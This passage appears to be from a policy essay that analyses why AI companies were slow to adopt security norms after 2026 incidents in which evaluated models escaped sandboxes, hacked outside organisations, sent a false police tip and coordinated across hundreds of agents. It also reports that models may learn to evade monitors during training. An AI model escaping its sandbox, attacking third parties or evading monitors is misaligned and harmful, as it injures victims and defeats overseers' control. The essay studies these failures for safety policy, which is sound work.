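Much of this would look familiar to a penetration tester, but it covered hacking tests, and the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police came from a test of ordinary web pages. In August Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations for models that had escaped or exploited a badly configured sandbox. That search could miss a model that had been given internet access on purpose, because such a model doesn't need to escape. Anthropic found the tip only in late September, and in October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

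The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic says it has now notified everyone affected by the four hacking incidents. In July, the company was still trying to reach one victim.

### Reporting deadlines and audits

OpenAI has set targets for how quickly it publicly discloses misbehaviour by its models. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a process in which any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases involving third parties generally follow a slower track. That is defensible for publication, since a victim may want time to repair its systems, but OpenAI should tell victims before it tells the public. The earliest of the six incidents dated from the previous October, so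 the old process had taken about eleven months to disclose it.

OpenAI says it would accept a legal duty to notify organisations whose security a model gets around during development or testing. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, supports requiring "prompt written notice" if the model materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information, but does not specify a deadline.

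State laws do set deadlines, but for reports to the state. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes the two main ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

These deadlines would have made little difference in July. OpenAI went public a day after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, which would have met both deadlines. Anthropic went public six days after identifying its first victims, which would have met California's deadline but missed New York's. The long delays came before either company noticed the intrusions, and a deadline that starts at discovery doesn't shorten them. California's definition of a critical incident is also narrow. It covers a loss of control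 that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer, so data theft that causes no physical harm may not count.

Outside audits could find problems that reporting laws miss. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so companies may hire auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check. The agreement is voluntary. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but only from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

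As of early December, the companies say the isolation, the halt system and Anthropic's blocking classifier are in force, but they have only promised the audits.

### Measurement and competition

AI companies adopted many of these security norms only after an accident. A good explanation of this delay should predict which norms a company adopts early and which it puts off. If a company skipped a norm and the explanation gives no reason why, that counts against the explanation.

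One possible explanation is that companies resist security norms that would distort their measurements. If so, they should remove filters and limits from tests but accept any norm that doesn't affect the score. The evidence fits the first prediction well. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that companies' published policies share an intention to run evaluations in a way that doesn't underestimate a model's full abilities. These policies therefore gave companies a reason to remove safeguards during tests.

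The second half doesn't fit the evidence well. OpenAI didn't run its reasoning monitors on the July tests, even though a passive monitor has no effect on the score. Good measurement didn't require a shared login or impossible exercises either. Anthropic has since resumed its hacking evaluations in sealed environments, which suggests most of the earlier openness was unnecessary.

Competition predicts something else: companies should adopt cheap norms and postpone expensive ones. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. It froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. Monitoring is expensive as well. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts OpenAI's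 extra computing at 20% and calls this a fifth of a cluster. (An extra 20% would be a sixth of the new total, which is still a lot.)

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which OpenAI's leaders say that the company's pause hurt its competitive position, and that a laboratory holding back alone can fall behind. They want shared rules but do not specify the exact threshold. This argument serves OpenAI's interests, since shared rules would slow its rivals too, but the reasoning is sound.

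Competition probably explains why OpenAI restarted its tests so soon in July better than it explains how any of the organizations designed their tests. Some of the missing norms take almost no effort to follow, such as adding a line to the prompt that forbids using the internet, or spending a minute checking whether a fictional company's name belongs to a real one. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no product or competitors, also gave unfiltered models an open internet connection without anyone watching closely.

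### A threat model without the model in it

The companies may have been guarding against the wrong threat. If so, we would expect their defences to have been strong against thieves but weak against the agents they were testing.

In April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve its defences, partly because well-resourced attackers would want to steal its new models. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. The effort was expensive and began before any of the public scandals. But Anthropic concedes that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by outside partners.

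OpenAI's written policy had a similar gap. Under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needed adequate safeguards before release, and only a model with "Critical" capability also needed them during development. The model behind most of the July attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule tied to release barely covered it. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI had also focused its reasoning monitors more on staff use of coding agents than on research runs.

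OpenAI had given some thought to what the model itself might do. Its network controls were meant to stop uncontrolled outgoing traffic from research workloads, and one of its engineers had warned publicly on 1 July that an overzealous model might try to take over its sandbox. But OpenAI seems to have imagined a single agent going out of bounds, whereas hundreds worked together for days. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that models had improved faster than expected, but that OpenAI also had internal things to fix.

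This is the best single explanation for July. It is a weaker explanation for 20 September, when everyone at OpenAI knew that a model might try to escape and one got out anyway.

### Separate training and separate teams

Interview studies suggest that many people who build ML systems never learned to think like security engineers. In a 2023 USENIX Security paper, Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers about why companies rarely defend their models against attack. They found three main barriers: employers offered little motivation or teaching on the subject, practitioners couldn't judge how much risk they faced, and their organisations rewarded other goals. In 2020, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their ML systems.

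More recent interviews support this view but don't settle the question. *Organization Matters* found that the meaning of red teaming varied with the employer. The security researchers whom Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed relied heavily on what their supervisors had taught them. If norms pass from supervisor to student this way, someone trained in an ML group has few chances to learn security's norms.

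None of these studies covered the staff who run hacking evaluations at the largest AI companies, and those staff may know far more about security than Mink's data scientists did. The 2020 and 2023 interviews were also about attacks from outside, at a time when few models could attack anything themselves.

Separating teams should produce failures where one hands over to another, and OpenAI had several. One team saw the agents' message board in May, but the leaders who handled the July emergency didn't know what it meant. The September escape may be another example. Before a fix in February, Check Point had shown OpenAI that DNS lookups could carry data out of ChatGPT's code sandbox. If the escape used a similar hole, what the people securing the product had learned still hadn't been applied to the research environment by September. OpenAI now says that misbehaviour by agents doesn't always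 fit its categories of safety or security incident, and it is putting both under one response plan.

Expertise alone wasn't enough. Irregular, which built the ranges that Claude escaped from, specialises in AI security. The AI Security Institute already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations. Its staff knew the norm and made an exception, which training wouldn't have prevented.

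### Weak law and unpatchable flaws

If companies ignored norms because breaking them carried no legal risk, their conduct should improve as that risk rises. Before July the risk was low, because hacking law mostly requires intent and nobody had tested it on an escaped agent. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets its legal duties. OpenAI keeps the practices that go further in a separate document, which it can revise itself.

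Legal pressure alone doesn't easily explain these changes, because OpenAI and Anthropic made most of them between July and October. California sued OpenAI in November, and New York's deadline hasn't yet taken effect. Fear of future law may have contributed, since Alabama had issued a subpoena by August and Congress was considering several bills. By October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* was asking governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. Embarrassment and alarm seem at least as likely as any statute to have prompted the changes.

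Legal risk can also make companies behave worse, because a company that expects to be sued has reason to say less. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right to delay publicly disclosing an incident for legal reasons.

The last explanation is that many AI flaws have no patch. This would lead companies to welcome reports of ordinary bugs and resist reports of jailbreaks, which is roughly what happened. OpenAI told JFrog about the vulnerability in Artifactory within a day of finding the takeover. Anthropic's main bounty excludes jailbreaks, and few AI vendors of any kind expressly accept reports of them, though the companies did set up separate bounties for the worst ones. But the difficulty of patching a model doesn't affect whether to disconnect a test from the internet or telephone a victim, so this explanation accounts for only two or three rows of the table.

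### Norms that deserve resistance

Some apparent resistance may be good judgement. A 2024 survey of 271 practitioners by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues found that academic attacks on AI often assume the attacker has more information than real systems reveal. A practitioner could be right not to spend a month defending against such an attack.

In ordinary security, it makes sense to block an intruder whenever a detector fires. In reinforcement learning, however, a model that loses reward every time a monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor and keep misbehaving. Human attackers also learn from detection, but a model in training gets thousands of practice rounds on the defender's own computers. Anthropic therefore altered its classifier before using it in training, to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

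Safety cases may also transfer poorly. An engineer can argue that a bridge is safe because steel behaves predictably. OpenAI doubts that it can yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody has studied. A long safety case that reassures people without good evidence could be worse than an honest list of unknowns. Still, requiring someone to write down why they think a test is sealed would be useful.

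The failures in 2026 involved network connections, shared passwords, unclear limits and ignored alarms. In these areas, a program that learns needs much the same treatment as any other untrusted program. OpenAI wrote in its report that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication "remain as vital as ever". The failures didn't involve the norms that AI companies had the best reasons to resist, such as fixed deadlines for jailbreaks.

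Security engineers could in turn borrow the practice of publishing detailed records of incidents. Companies that suffer or cause a break-in rarely publish the full record of what the intruder did. Anthropic released a transcript of Claude Mythos 5's run, modified to make the signs that the target was real clearer, so that other researchers could build on its analysis. They can now check whether the model continued because it misjudged whether the target was real or because that made no difference to what it did.
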